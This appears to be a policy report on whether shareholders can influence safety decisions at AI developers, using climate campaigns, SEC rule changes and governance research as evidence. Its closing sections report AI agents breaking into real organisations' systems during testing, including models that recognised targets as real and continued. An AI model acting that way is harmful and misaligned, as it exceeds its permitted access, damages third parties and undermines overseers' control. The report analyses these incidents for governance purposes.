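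Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether the company has to print a proposal. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) acknowledges that existing state law does not require companies to print these proposals, so in practice most could refuse. Microsoft's promise to keep accepting proposals through 2027 would then matter much more than it does now.

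A campaigner could still raise a proposal at the meeting and send voting materials to other shareholders at its own expense, but the SEC has proposed changing those rules too. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), a company that left such a proposal off its proxy card could still use the proxies it received to vote on it. The company would have to describe the proposal, say how it would vote, and provide a box that shareholders could tick to stop it from using their votes. Suppose shareholders with 60% of all votes returned the company's card, and those with 6% ticked the box. Management could then cast the remaining 54% against the proposal, enough to defeat it even if no shareholder had chosen to vote against it.

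Large managers would probably notice the box, so it might affect individual investors more. The SEC also proposes to stop accepting the notices investors file when they urge others to vote a certain way, so campaigners would lose a cheap way to reach other shareholders.

The SEC's main argument is that Congress never gave it the power to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, a matter that states normally control. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, adds that states now compete to attract companies and would have a reason to design sensible rules. He denies that the SEC is trying to silence shareholders. The agency also expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal.

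McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He cites research in which passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% abnormal rise in the share price. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is $52 billion, so even a small chance of such a gain would be worth far more than $49,000. But the research covers governance proposals that passed, so it is weak evidence about AI proposals, which have all failed. The better argument for keeping AI proposals is that they can draw attention to a risk before it causes a loss, though nobody has managed to put a dollar value on that benefit.

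Investor advocates also fear that competition between states will become a "race to the bottom", according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Managers and boards usually take the lead in deciding where a company incorporates, so a state that wants their business has more reason to please them than to please a pension fund with a few thousand shares.

Abolishing the rule would not affect director elections, so investors could still vote against a director over AI, but they would lose the clearest way to tell the board why. A vote against a committee chair might be about AI, pay or unequal voting rights. An index manager could explain its vote to the board in private, but if it said too much about its next vote, it could lose the right to file on Schedule 13G.

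### The Texas limits at SpaceX

SpaceX already has some of the restrictions that investor advocates fear. It requires anyone who submits a proposal to have held 3% of its voting shares for six months and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. A 2025 Texas law permits these limits, although it also includes a $1 million holding as an alternative to the 3%.

At the IPO price, 3% of SpaceX was worth more than $45 billion. If the Big Three bought a fifth of the shares on offer, they spent $15 billion between them, which would leave them well short of 3%. Any sizeable pension fund could meet a $1 million threshold.

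At a company where Musk has most of the votes and other shareholders have less than 15%, a campaigner can't meet the 67% requirement without soliciting him. Soliciting him alone might be enough, which would make the requirement easy to meet, but he could still vote the proposal down.

While Rule 14a-8 is in force, a small shareholder might argue that the federal rule still obliges SpaceX to print a proposal. SpaceX could answer that the rule lets it exclude proposals that are improper under state law. If the SEC abolishes the rule, the shareholder loses that argument and only the Texas limits apply.

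Texas also lets a company require a shareholder to own up to 3% of its shares before bringing a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. These suits can matter for safety because directors may be liable if they ignored a central risk to the business. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. If a SpaceX AI model caused a comparable disaster, a 3% requirement would prevent nearly every outside shareholder from bringing such a suit.

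## What investor campaigns on climate achieved

Investors have pressed oil companies and other large polluters on climate change for about two decades, mostly under looser legal limits than they face now. Their campaigns are the best-documented test of whether diversified shareholders can change conduct that harms others.

A campaign can get a company to disclose its emissions, promise to cut them, or actually cut them. Only cutting them reduces the harm. The rough equivalents for an AI developer are publishing a safety policy, promising to follow it, and holding back or securing a model when the policy requires it.

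### How a 0.02% stake won three seats at Exxon

In 2017 BlackRock and Vanguard voted for a proposal asking Exxon to report on the risks that climate change posed to its business. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021) reports that this was the first time Vanguard had opposed a company's management on such a request. The proposal passed. Exxon published a report the next year but kept investing heavily in new oil and gas.

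In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, nominated four candidates for Exxon's twelve-member board. It had about $250 million in assets and owned 0.02% of the company, according to Ball, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*

Engine No. 1 argued mainly that Exxon was a bad investment. The company's market value had halved in ten years while its net debt grew from $8 billion to $63 billion. Engine No. 1 said Exxon was developing reserves that would be profitable only if oil sold for more than $87 a barrel, while its competitors needed $47 to $60. If climate policy reduced demand for oil, Exxon's reserves would be among the first to become worthless. Yet Exxon planned to spend only $3 billion of its $125 billion five-year budget on hydrogen and carbon capture. Engine No. 1 also pointed out that none of the independent directors had worked in the oil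 and gas industry.

Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, held more than a hundred meetings with institutional investors. Exxon appointed three new directors of its own choosing. The appointments won over one hedge fund but not the index managers. The table shows how the advisors recommended voting and how the Big Three voted in May 2021.

| Engine No. 1 candidate | Votes (millions) | ISS | Glass Lewis | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
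| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaisa Hietala (won) | 1,511 | For | – | For | For | For |
| Gregory Goff (won) | 1,426 | For | For | For | For | – |
| Alexander Karsner (won) | 1,218 | For | For | For | – | For |
| Anders Runevad (lost) | 295 | – | – | – | – | – |

Karsner beat the best-placed losing candidate by 73 million votes. BlackRock alone held 283 million shares, so he could not have won without its votes. Van Wert estimates that the Big Three together cast close to 30% of the votes at the meeting.

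The index managers explained their votes in terms of Exxon's own prospects. BlackRock was worried about the company's strategy and long-term financial performance, and Vanguard wanted directors who knew the energy industry. Some pension funds also accepted the universal owner's argument that a successful move away from fossil fuels would protect the rest of their investments, but Engine No. 1 didn't need the index managers to accept it to win their votes.

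Exxon's shareholders supported some climate proposals far more than others. A request for a report on the company's climate lobbying won 64.2% of the vote, and one for an analysis of how it would fare under different climate scenarios won 49.4%. A proposal to audit its environmental spending, which the filers presented as a check for greenwashing, won 5.4%.

An AI campaigner would find it hard to copy this approach, because Exxon had lost its shareholders a great deal of money, while the large AI developers have mostly made theirs rich. A campaigner could perhaps make a similar case against a developer whose carelessness had already led to an expensive accident.

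### What Exxon did afterwards

Later in 2021 Exxon announced new emissions goals for 2030, including a 20–30% cut in greenhouse gas intensity (emissions per unit of output) from its 2016 level. In December 2025 ExxonMobil (2025) said it had already met this goal and expected to meet its methane goal in 2026.

Exxon's emissions intensity was already falling before the new directors arrived. According to ExxonMobil's data, it fell from 28.2 tonnes per 100 tonnes of output in 2016 to 25.8 in 2021, or about 9% in five years. A 20% cut from 2016 would bring it to 22.6, so it must have fallen by at least another 12% in the four years after 2021. This somewhat faster decline fits the view that the campaign helped, but changes in what Exxon owned and produced could also explain it.

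A company can meet an intensity goal without cutting its total emissions. If output grows by 25% while intensity falls by 20%, the total stays the same. Exxon produced about 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 and plans to produce 5.5 million by 2030. Some of that growth comes from buying Pioneer, another oil producer, and the purchase itself just moves emissions from one company to another. Exxon's goals also leave out the emissions from burning the fuel it sells, which are most of the total.

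Exxon now plans about $20 billion of lower-emission investment from 2025 to 2030, down from an earlier plan of $30 billion. The $20 billion is still much more than the $3 billion that Engine No. 1 complained about, although it covers more kinds of project. According to Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025), Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, blamed the cut on weak customer demand and less supportive government policies. If he is right, subsidies and customers have influenced this spending more than the three directors have.

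Exxon also became more aggressive towards campaigners. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their proposal for faster emissions cuts off the ballot. Exxon argued, among other things, that similar proposals had won too few votes to qualify again. Support had fallen from about 27% in 2022 to about 11% in 2023, below the 15% that Rule 14a-8 requires at a second vote. The investors soon withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the case until Arjuna promised not to file more climate proposals at the company. All three of Engine No. 1's successful candidates were on the board at the time. CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, voted against every Exxon director in protest, but shareholders re-elected them all.

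Exxon then sought the votes of small investors, who held about 47% of its shares in 2021 and often didn't vote. It created a programme that lets them give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends, which lasts until they cancel it. They can exclude contested board elections and large mergers from the instruction.

Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, puts the additional small-investor votes at about 3% of Exxon's shares. Karsner's margin in 2021 was 1.7% of the shares, so he would have lost if standing instructions had given his closest rival another 3%. In 2026 the New York City pension funds proposed that Exxon offer small investors other voting policies. ISS supported the proposal, but it won only 23.5% of the vote. At the same meeting, 71.2% of votes favoured moving Exxon's legal home to Texas.

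Microsoft or Amazon could adopt a similar programme. It would matter most in a close vote, which is the only kind outside investors could hope to win on AI safety.

### Did investors get companies to disclose and promise more?

The Exxon case can't show what the company would have done without the campaign, so researchers have compared many companies. The main difficulty is that investors may target companies that are about to act anyway and then take the credit.

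Climate Action 100+, the largest coalition of investors on climate, began in 2017 with 225 members. By 2023 it had more than 700, who together held an average of 19.5% of the shares in the companies it targeted. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) uses the way the coalition selected those companies to test whether investors targeted ones that were already willing to change. The coalition chose the first 100 by estimated emissions, regardless of their willingness to change, and its members then added 61 more at their own discretion. If investors were picking easy wins, the second group should look more successful.

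Hastreiter compared how both targeted groups changed after 2017 with how other large polluters did. He used a language model to measure how much of each company's annual report dealt with climate. Disclosure rose about as much at the other polluters as at the targeted companies, so the coalition had no detectable effect on disclosure.

Hastreiter found no effect on targets for 2025, but the targeted companies did set more ambitious targets for 2035 and 2050. Most of that effect came from the companies that investors had picked by hand. For 2050 targets, the estimated effect on the hand-picked group was nearly three times that on the first 100, where it was only weakly significant. Investors may have known which companies were about to announce targets. Hastreiter takes seriously the more favorable explanation, that investors were good at finding companies that would respond to pressure. Today's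 executives also risk very little by setting a target for 2050, since few of them will still be in charge then.

The coalition's effect was no greater where its members owned more of the company, which casts some doubt on the idea that companies listen to the Big Three because of their large stakes. The comparison companies also faced pressure from some of the same investors, which could hide an effect common to both groups. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain his negative results.

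*Climate Risk Engagements*, a study of one very large investor, found more favourable results. Companies were more likely to adopt a target based on climate science and to disclose climate information after the investor talked to them about climate risk. But the investor chose which companies to talk to, so the study is less able to rule out that the investor picked companies already likely to make these changes.

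A randomised trial avoids this problem. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, worked with a company that compiles stock indexes, including some for climate-conscious investors. Their sample was 1,227 companies in these indexes that had no target registered with the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets against the Paris Agreement. The index provider's chief executive then wrote to the chairs of 300 of these companies, chosen at random, asking them to commit to a target.

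A year later, 63 of the 300 (21.0%) had committed to a target or set one, compared with 146 of the other 927 (15.7%). If the letters had done nothing, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The letters therefore produced roughly 16 extra commitments or targets, or one for every 19 letters.

The letter also carried a threat. Under the index rules, a company without an approved target loses weight in the indexes each year and drops out in 2030, as Heeb and Kölbel (2025) explain in a later presentation. The companies that got no letter faced the same public rule, so the trial measured the effect of drawing attention to the rule. Funds directly tracking the indexes held only about $100 million, although much larger institutions also licensed the indexes. Heeb and Kölbel warn against extrapolating the result to campaigns that lack a credible threat or a request that companies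 can meet at reasonable cost.

An ordinary index fund can't threaten to sell. But an index provider could create an AI index that gives less weight to developers that don't let outsiders test their models, and then write to those companies' chairs. The trial suggests that such a letter might get a promise from a company that was already close to making one.

### Did emissions fall?

*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) gives the best evidence that index managers themselves reduced emissions. It uses data on thousands of companies in 24 countries from 2005 to 2018. When the Big Three's stake in a large company rose by about two percentage points, a typical change, the company's emissions were about 2% lower the next year. The link appeared only once the three managers held more than 3–4% of the company, and it grew stronger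 as they made more public commitments on climate. The study found no link among smaller companies.

Companies with growing index ownership may differ from others in ways that also affect emissions. To address this, Ormazabal and colleagues studied companies near the boundary between two US stock indexes, one of the 1,000 largest companies and one of the next 2,000. Small, fairly random changes in market value determine which index these companies join, and those just below the boundary tend to end up with more Big Three ownership. Their emissions later fell too. This makes the result more credible, but companies near the boundary are far smaller than Exxon or Microsoft, so it is weaker evidence of how the largest companies respond.

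Hastreiter found no effect of Climate Action 100+ on emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. His estimate was almost exactly zero and precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Both studies can be right, because a company that sells a coal plant reduces its total emissions, which Ormazabal and colleagues measured, but the plant may keep running under a new owner. The coalition did not explicitly ask for emissions cuts until 2023, after Hastreiter's data ended, so earlier promises may still have an effect.

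*Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), a working paper since updated, reports that the letters in the trial raised the share of companies with a climate target or commitment by 6.4 percentage points within two years and lowered reported emissions by about 18% after four. The paper found no detectable effect on the companies' market value.

The extra targets probably did not cause the whole 18% fall in emissions. If 18% is the average for all 300 companies, then even if the extra 6.4% that set targets had cut their emissions to zero, the average would have fallen by only 6.4%. Either other companies that got the letter also cut emissions or changed how they reported them, or the estimate is too high. The effect on targets is easier to believe because it is modest and comes from an independent public register.

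Investors probably got some companies to promise more on climate, and may have reduced emissions a little. The evidence for a large effect on emissions is weak. The most favourable study of index managers ends in 2018, before they largely stopped supporting climate proposals.

### Why support for climate proposals collapsed

Average support for environmental, social and governance proposals rose from about 10% in 2004 to 29% in 2019, according to figures cited by Van Wert. Support for climate proposals peaked in 2021, when the Exxon lobbying proposal passed and 61% of votes at Chevron favoured cutting the emissions from customers' use of its products. By 2026, average support for environmental and social proposals had fallen to 10%, or 15.2% excluding proposals from conservative groups, according to Westcott. No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026.

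Campaigners are also filing fewer proposals. Zepralka and colleagues counted 182 environmental proposals in 2024, 138 in 2025 and 97 in 2026. The number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell by 47% in the last year, according to data Randall reports.

The large managers left the climate alliances over the same period. Vanguard quit the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022, and BlackRock followed in January 2025. Climate Action 100+ lost some of its largest members in February 2024, when State Street and JPMorgan's asset manager left and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international business. The coalition had recently begun to ask members to press companies for emissions cuts as well as disclosure and targets. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and in talks with companies. Political pressure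 was also growing at the time. The coalition still had more than 600 members in July 2025.

There are three main explanations for the fall in votes, and all of them are partly right.

One explanation for the decline in support is that proposals became more demanding. In November 2021 SEC staff made it harder for companies to exclude prescriptive proposals, and more of these proposals reached the ballot in 2022. Investors who had voted for a report on climate risk did not necessarily want to set an oil company's emissions targets. The 2026 results also support this explanation. Westcott attributes the end of the decline partly to less prescriptive requests. The season's most popular environmental or social proposal, which asked the homebuilder NVR to report on its emissions, won 47.1% of the vote.

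Oil companies also became very profitable. Energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Exxon earned a record profit of about $56 billion that year. The argument that Exxon was wasting its shareholders' money then looked much weaker. Higher profits probably explain some of the fall in support for shareholder proposals at oil companies, but they can't explain why support also fell for diversity proposals and for proposals at technology companies.

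Political pressure best explains the later part of the decline. By Westcott's count, which leaves out proposals from conservative groups, ISS supported 72% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, 50% in 2023 and 55% in 2024. In 2025 it supported 13%. The proposals can't have become so much worse in a year, especially since SEC staff had just made prescriptive ones easier to exclude. High oil profits don't explain the drop either, because they were well below their peak. By then, Donald Trump had returned to office, Republicans in Congress had accused Climate Action 100+ of being a "climate cartel", and several states were suing the Big Three over coal.

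*Climate Risk Engagements* finds that the backlash also reduced private talks about climate, particularly in industries where climate matters less to profits. Managers seem to have kept the conversations they could most easily defend on financial grounds. Campaigners on AI safety should expect managers to do the same, so it would help to explain how a weak test or a stolen model could hurt the developer's own shareholders.

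Some controversial requests still attract support despite political pressure. Proposals asking companies to disclose their political spending averaged 31.6% support in 2026, more than any other environmental or social topic, and ISS backed nearly all of them. These requests are familiar, cost little to meet and vary little between companies. No AI safety proposal has been around long enough to become routine in this way.

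### How AI safety differs from climate

Emissions data are poor, even though greenhouse gases are much easier to measure than the risk of an AI accident. When Hastreiter ranked companies by emissions using a different database from the one Climate Action 100+ used, only 46 of the coalition's targets appeared in the top 100. AI risk has no agreed unit, and a developer that avoids an accident may have been careful or lucky. Investors can't sensibly reward or punish a company if they can't tell whether it has improved, so the difficulty of measuring AI risk lowers the odds that campaigns on AI safety will succeed, compared with those on climate.

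AI safety campaigns are also at a disadvantage because they have no agreed standard to cite. A climate campaigner can ask a company for a target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative. In 2022 that usually meant cutting total emissions by at least 4.2% a year. The initiative publicly lists companies that commit to a target and don't follow through, and by July 2023 more than 5,400 companies had a commitment or an approved target. No comparable body is widely trusted to decide whether an AI developer has tested a model well enough, so a campaigner has to ask for something vague or write the standard into the proposal, which managers then call prescriptive. This disadvantage could shrink quickly if developers and governments agreed on a standard.

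Only six listed companies build frontier AI, while Climate Action 100+ has to deal with 169 companies in many industries and countries. A campaigner can study all six closely, and a change at one of them affects a sizeable part of the total risk. But a method that rarely works is much less useful with so few targets. If letters to the six developers succeeded as often as those in the trial, they would produce about 0.3 extra promises in total. Campaigners would need to persuade particular companies instead of relying on a low success rate across many.

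Founder control makes such campaigns harder to win at AI developers other than Microsoft and Amazon. Hietala, the most popular of Engine No. 1's candidates, received votes from about half of the shares voted at Exxon. Outside investors cast about 32% of the votes counted at Alphabet in 2026, so the same level of support among them would have been about 16% of the total. Engine No. 1 would have won no board seats at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, and at Anthropic it would have needed the founders to disagree with one another.

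Climate campaigns are also slow. Four years passed between the 2017 vote on disclosure at Exxon and the election of new directors, and another four before Exxon said it had met its intensity goal. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. In one respect they can change faster than oil companies, because a board can delay a release within a week, whereas wells and refineries last for decades. But investors have to convince the board first, and they can vote at only one meeting a year. On balance, the slow pace makes such campaigns less likely to succeed at AI developers.

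How much cost deters a company depends on what investors request. An oil company's main product causes the harm, so deep emissions cuts eventually mean selling less of it. An AI developer can make its models safer and still sell them, and a serious accident would hurt it badly. Investors therefore have better odds when they request stronger testing and security, which cost little compared with the revenue from a successful model. This advantage doesn't extend to requests for long delays, which could send customers to a competitor.

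Exxon's record follows this pattern. ExxonMobil reports that by 2025 it had cut its methane emissions per unit of output by more than 60% from the 2016 level. Methane is the main component of the natural gas it sells, so it can recover some of the cost of stopping a leak by selling the gas it saves. Over the same years, it kept expanding its oil production. An AI developer under similar pressure would probably tighten the security of its model weights long before it delayed a launch.

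## How a vote could reach a safety decision

Shareholders never vote on whether to release a model. Executives usually make that decision. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff who find a high-risk capability send an assessment and a recommendation to senior executives or their delegates, who make the final decision. The board hires and pays those executives but doesn't normally review each release. At OpenAI, however, a committee of directors can delay a launch over safety concerns.

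To affect a safety decision, a vote has to change what directors do, and the directors have to change what executives do. The board might carry out an advisory proposal, or directors might act because they fear losing votes. The company might agree to something in private talks. It might also publish information that regulators, customers or rivals use.

### When a board does what shareholders ask

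The board of at least one AI developer has acted on an advisory vote about an awkward subject. In November 2021, 78% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on how well its sexual harassment policies worked. About six weeks later, the board announced that it had hired a law firm to review the policies. Microsoft published the results in November 2022, a year after the vote.

Many boards don't carry out shareholder proposals that win a majority vote. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) studied such proposals at US companies between 1997 and 2004. The share that boards carried out almost doubled over the period, but only to a little over 40%. Boards were more likely to act when support was higher and the shareholder behind the proposal was more influential.

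This figure is too high for AI proposals, none of which has passed. There is less evidence on the effect of large minority votes, and most of it comes from votes on pay. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2013) found that British companies often responded to heavy opposition by removing the terms investors had criticised, such as generous payments to executives who failed. Deleting a contract clause is cheap and publishing another report is fairly cheap, but delaying a model is expensive.

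A large minority vote may have had some effect at Apple. The company published much more about AI in the year after 37.5% of votes favoured a report on the subject, but other technology companies also published more about AI over that period.

Proxy advisors add some pressure on boards after a vote. ISS considers opposing directors if the board ignored a proposal that won a majority the year before. Glass Lewis expects boards to respond to proposals that reach 30% support, and at companies with unequal voting rights it looks at how unaffiliated shareholders voted. Alphabet's training-data proposal could therefore meet that threshold despite its low official result.

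### What happens to directors who lose votes

*Does Majority Voting Improve Board Accountability?* (Choi, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) found that directors rarely fail to win a majority, and that those who fail usually keep their seats. But it also found that companies that adopted majority voting relatively late became more responsive to shareholders afterwards. Majority voting may therefore affect directors who never come close to losing.

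Opposition can also hurt a director who wins. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2019), in *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, found that directors who faced unusual opposition were more likely to leave the board or move to a less important role on it, and had fewer opportunities at other companies. Some of these directors may have been on their way out already, so the votes probably didn't cause all of these outcomes.

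Wells Fargo shows how a shareholder vote can put pressure on directors after a scandal. In September 2016, regulators fined the bank because employees had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. Shareholders re-elected every director the following April, but the chairman, Stephen Sanger, won only 56% of the vote. In August 2017 the bank announced that he and two other directors would retire. Regulators and politicians were also pressing the bank, so pressure from investors doesn't fully explain the retirements.

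Eleven months is quick for a shareholder campaign, but the harm had already happened. For votes against directors to prevent an AI accident, directors must expect investors to blame them personally and must know enough about the company's testing to intervene.

### What private talks achieve

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Dimson, Karakaş and Li, is the best-known study of private engagement. It uses the records of a large investment manager that contacted 613 US companies about environmental, social and governance concerns between 1999 and 2009. The manager recorded success in 18% of 2,152 attempts. Successes took about a year and a half on average, and usually two or three rounds of contact.

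Investors were more likely to succeed at companies that worried about their reputation and could afford to change, and both descriptions fit the large AI developers. Working together also helped investors on environmental and social issues. In the year after a successful attempt, a company's shares gained about 7 percentage points more than those of similar companies, while unsuccessful attempts were followed by no unusual gain or loss. This suggests that the changes at least didn't hurt shareholders, though companies with improving prospects may have been more willing to agree.

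An 18% success rate is encouraging for requests that a company can meet at low cost. But the manager itself decided what counted as success, and few of its requests were like asking a company to hold back its most important product. The study also ended long before SEC staff tightened their guidance on what large passive investors can say.

### Disclosure that others use

A 2010 law required mine owners listed on US exchanges to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report to the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests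 the companies gave up some output for safety.

The mining results are unusually good evidence that disclosure to investors can make a dangerous industry safer, and they support the case for the modest reports that most AI shareholder proposals request. But government inspectors wrote the citations that mining companies disclosed, and they applied the same rules to every mine. An AI developer writes its own safety report and chooses most of the tests, so it can disclose more and still give investors little they can compare across companies.

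### Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The following spring, it cited the committee as a reason to reject a shareholder proposal to put the audit committee in charge of AI. SHARE must have written the proposal after the board had agreed to create the new committee, because in the text, included in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, it objects to changes to that committee's charter in October 2025. This timing contradicts the claim in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* that this was the one shareholder proposal on the ballot that influenced the company.

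Shareholders did help create the committee, but through a lawsuit over antitrust risks. Two public pension funds, for Detroit's police and firefighters and for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Alphabet's directors of ignoring those risks for more than a decade. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), a filing by the funds' lawyers, describes how the funds, from February 2021, used a Delaware law that lets shareholders demand internal records and based the suit on the board papers they obtained. In April 2025 the two sides agreed on terms that included the new committee. The judge entered the final judgment on 22 October and kept the power to enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

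Showing that investors caused a change like this requires a record that they asked for it before the company decided, and evidence that the request affected the decision. The settlement provides both. Evidence that Google wouldn't have made the change anyway would strengthen the claim, but that is less certain. Governments had brought several antitrust cases against the company, so the board had its own reasons to improve oversight.

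Alphabet also promised to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) notes that this is total spending, not an additional $500 million. The funds' lawyers describe it as nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on such work in the previous three years, which implies earlier spending of a little over $125 million, or about $42 million a year. The settlement averages $50 million a year, so it requires an increase of at most a fifth.

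The committee existed for less than three months of 2025 and met once that year. Its three members also make up the audit committee, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), so the reorganisation brought in nobody new. The committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Alphabet's description of its duties doesn't mention model testing or a power to stop a release.

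The committee can, however, investigate whatever it considers necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. In principle, it could ask why managers released a model despite a worrying test result. The judge said the reforms could help "raise the alarm when it needs to be raised". Whether the committee has ever examined a frontier model isn't public.

This is the clearest case of shareholders changing how an AI developer's board oversees risk, but there is no evidence that it changed a safety decision. It also took four years and eight months from the first demand for records. A similar suit over AI would probably have to wait until a company had suffered large losses. In March 2025, Delaware also narrowed the records shareholders can demand, and index managers seldom lead shareholder litigation. The 2026 proposal had a much smaller effect. The board had to say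 which committees oversee AI in order to argue against it.

### Yearly meetings and faster releases

Mowshowitz mentions three versions of Claude Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5) that Anthropic had released by October 2026. A shareholder who objects to a release waits six months on average for the next annual meeting. A developer that releases a model every three months will have released two more by then.

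Getting a proposal onto the ballot takes longer. Under Rule 14a-8, a proposal must usually reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet's 2026 statement came out on 24 April, so proposals for the 2027 meeting are due around 25 December 2026. A shareholder who discovers a problem in January 2027 has to wait until about June 2028 for a vote. If the proposal passed and the board took a year to produce a report, as Microsoft's did, the report would appear in mid-2029, after nine or ten more releases.

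Votes are therefore badly suited to stopping a particular model. They could work better for a permanent rule, such as letting outsiders test every model before release, because the rule would also cover models the company hasn't built yet.

### What investors could request and check

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also publish reports on individual models. An investor can check whether a report came out on launch day, which outside groups tested the model, and whether the company has loosened its framework since last year. The investor can't tell how hard the testers tried, whether they had enough time, or whether an executive overruled them.

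Boards could act on several requests without taking over the management of each release.

| Request | What the board could do | What investors could check | What they couldn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | Require it before every major release | Who tested the model and when | Whether the company withheld access or results |
| Incident reporting | Set deadlines for telling the board and the public | How long the company took to disclose an incident | Incidents the company missed or hid |
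| A committee that can delay a release | Write the power into its charter | The charter and the members' experience | Whether the members would use the power |
| Pay tied to safety | Cut bonuses after safety failures | The targets and the payments | Whether the targets were demanding |

The last two have precedents, but neither came from a shareholder vote. OpenAI created its committee in 2024, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on safety protections when the company restructured in 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the portion of senior executives' bonuses that is based on individual performance. Microsoft had just received a scathing government review of a hack that exposed officials' emails.

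Tying pay to safety can backfire if the measure is poor. An executive who loses a bonus for every reported incident has a reason to report fewer. Rewarding prompt reporting and quick repairs would be safer, though outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the executive had earned the bonus.

Incident reporting would probably add the most to what investors know. SEC rules require a company to announce a breach of its own systems within four business days of deciding that the breach is material. The rules probably don't cover a model that breaks into someone else's systems and leaves the developer's data untouched. California requires large developers to report the most serious AI incidents to the state, but those reports are confidential and the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

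### When AI agents broke into other companies

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it didn't know whose agent. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). AI executives soon demanded more information (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face then published 23 pages on the attack, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

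OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Within another day it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

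Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. In four of these, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued. A newer research model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It was arranging an outside review by METR, an AI evaluation group. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted training.

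Both companies were private at the time, so public shareholders had no vote at either. A victim's report exposed OpenAI, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to stop its tests within two days. This response was far quicker than any shareholder campaign, which supports the case for requesting prompt incident reports. Investors could have learned little from Anthropic's published safety reports, since Anthropic itself didn't know about the break-ins. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third.

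The problem was much larger than these cases. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

### If it had happened at Microsoft

Suppose Microsoft had made OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Within a week, BlackRock could ask to speak to the directors who oversee AI. It could ask when they learned of the attack, who approved the test, and whether outsiders would review what went wrong. It could also say it would consider the board's oversight when it voted in December. If BlackRock demanded a halt to testing in return for its votes, it could lose its status as a passive investor. Vanguard could ask similar questions about oversight, but it would first have to say that it didn't intend to influence the company's operations.

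Microsoft's managers would probably have decided whether to stop the tests before the call. An index manager could more usefully ask whether the company had searched its old test records for similar incidents, since Anthropic found its own only by doing so. The manager could separately ask Alphabet, Amazon and Meta the same question that week. The antitrust risk should be low, because the manager would be asking each company to look for a problem, not to slow down. This is one of the few ways that owning shares in every developer gives an index manager an advantage over other investors.

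The 2026 annual meeting, in December, would come 140 days after the disclosure. Shareholder proposals are due around the start of July, so a proposal about the attack would probably have to wait until the December 2027 meeting. Investors could still vote against the responsible directors at the 2026 meeting.

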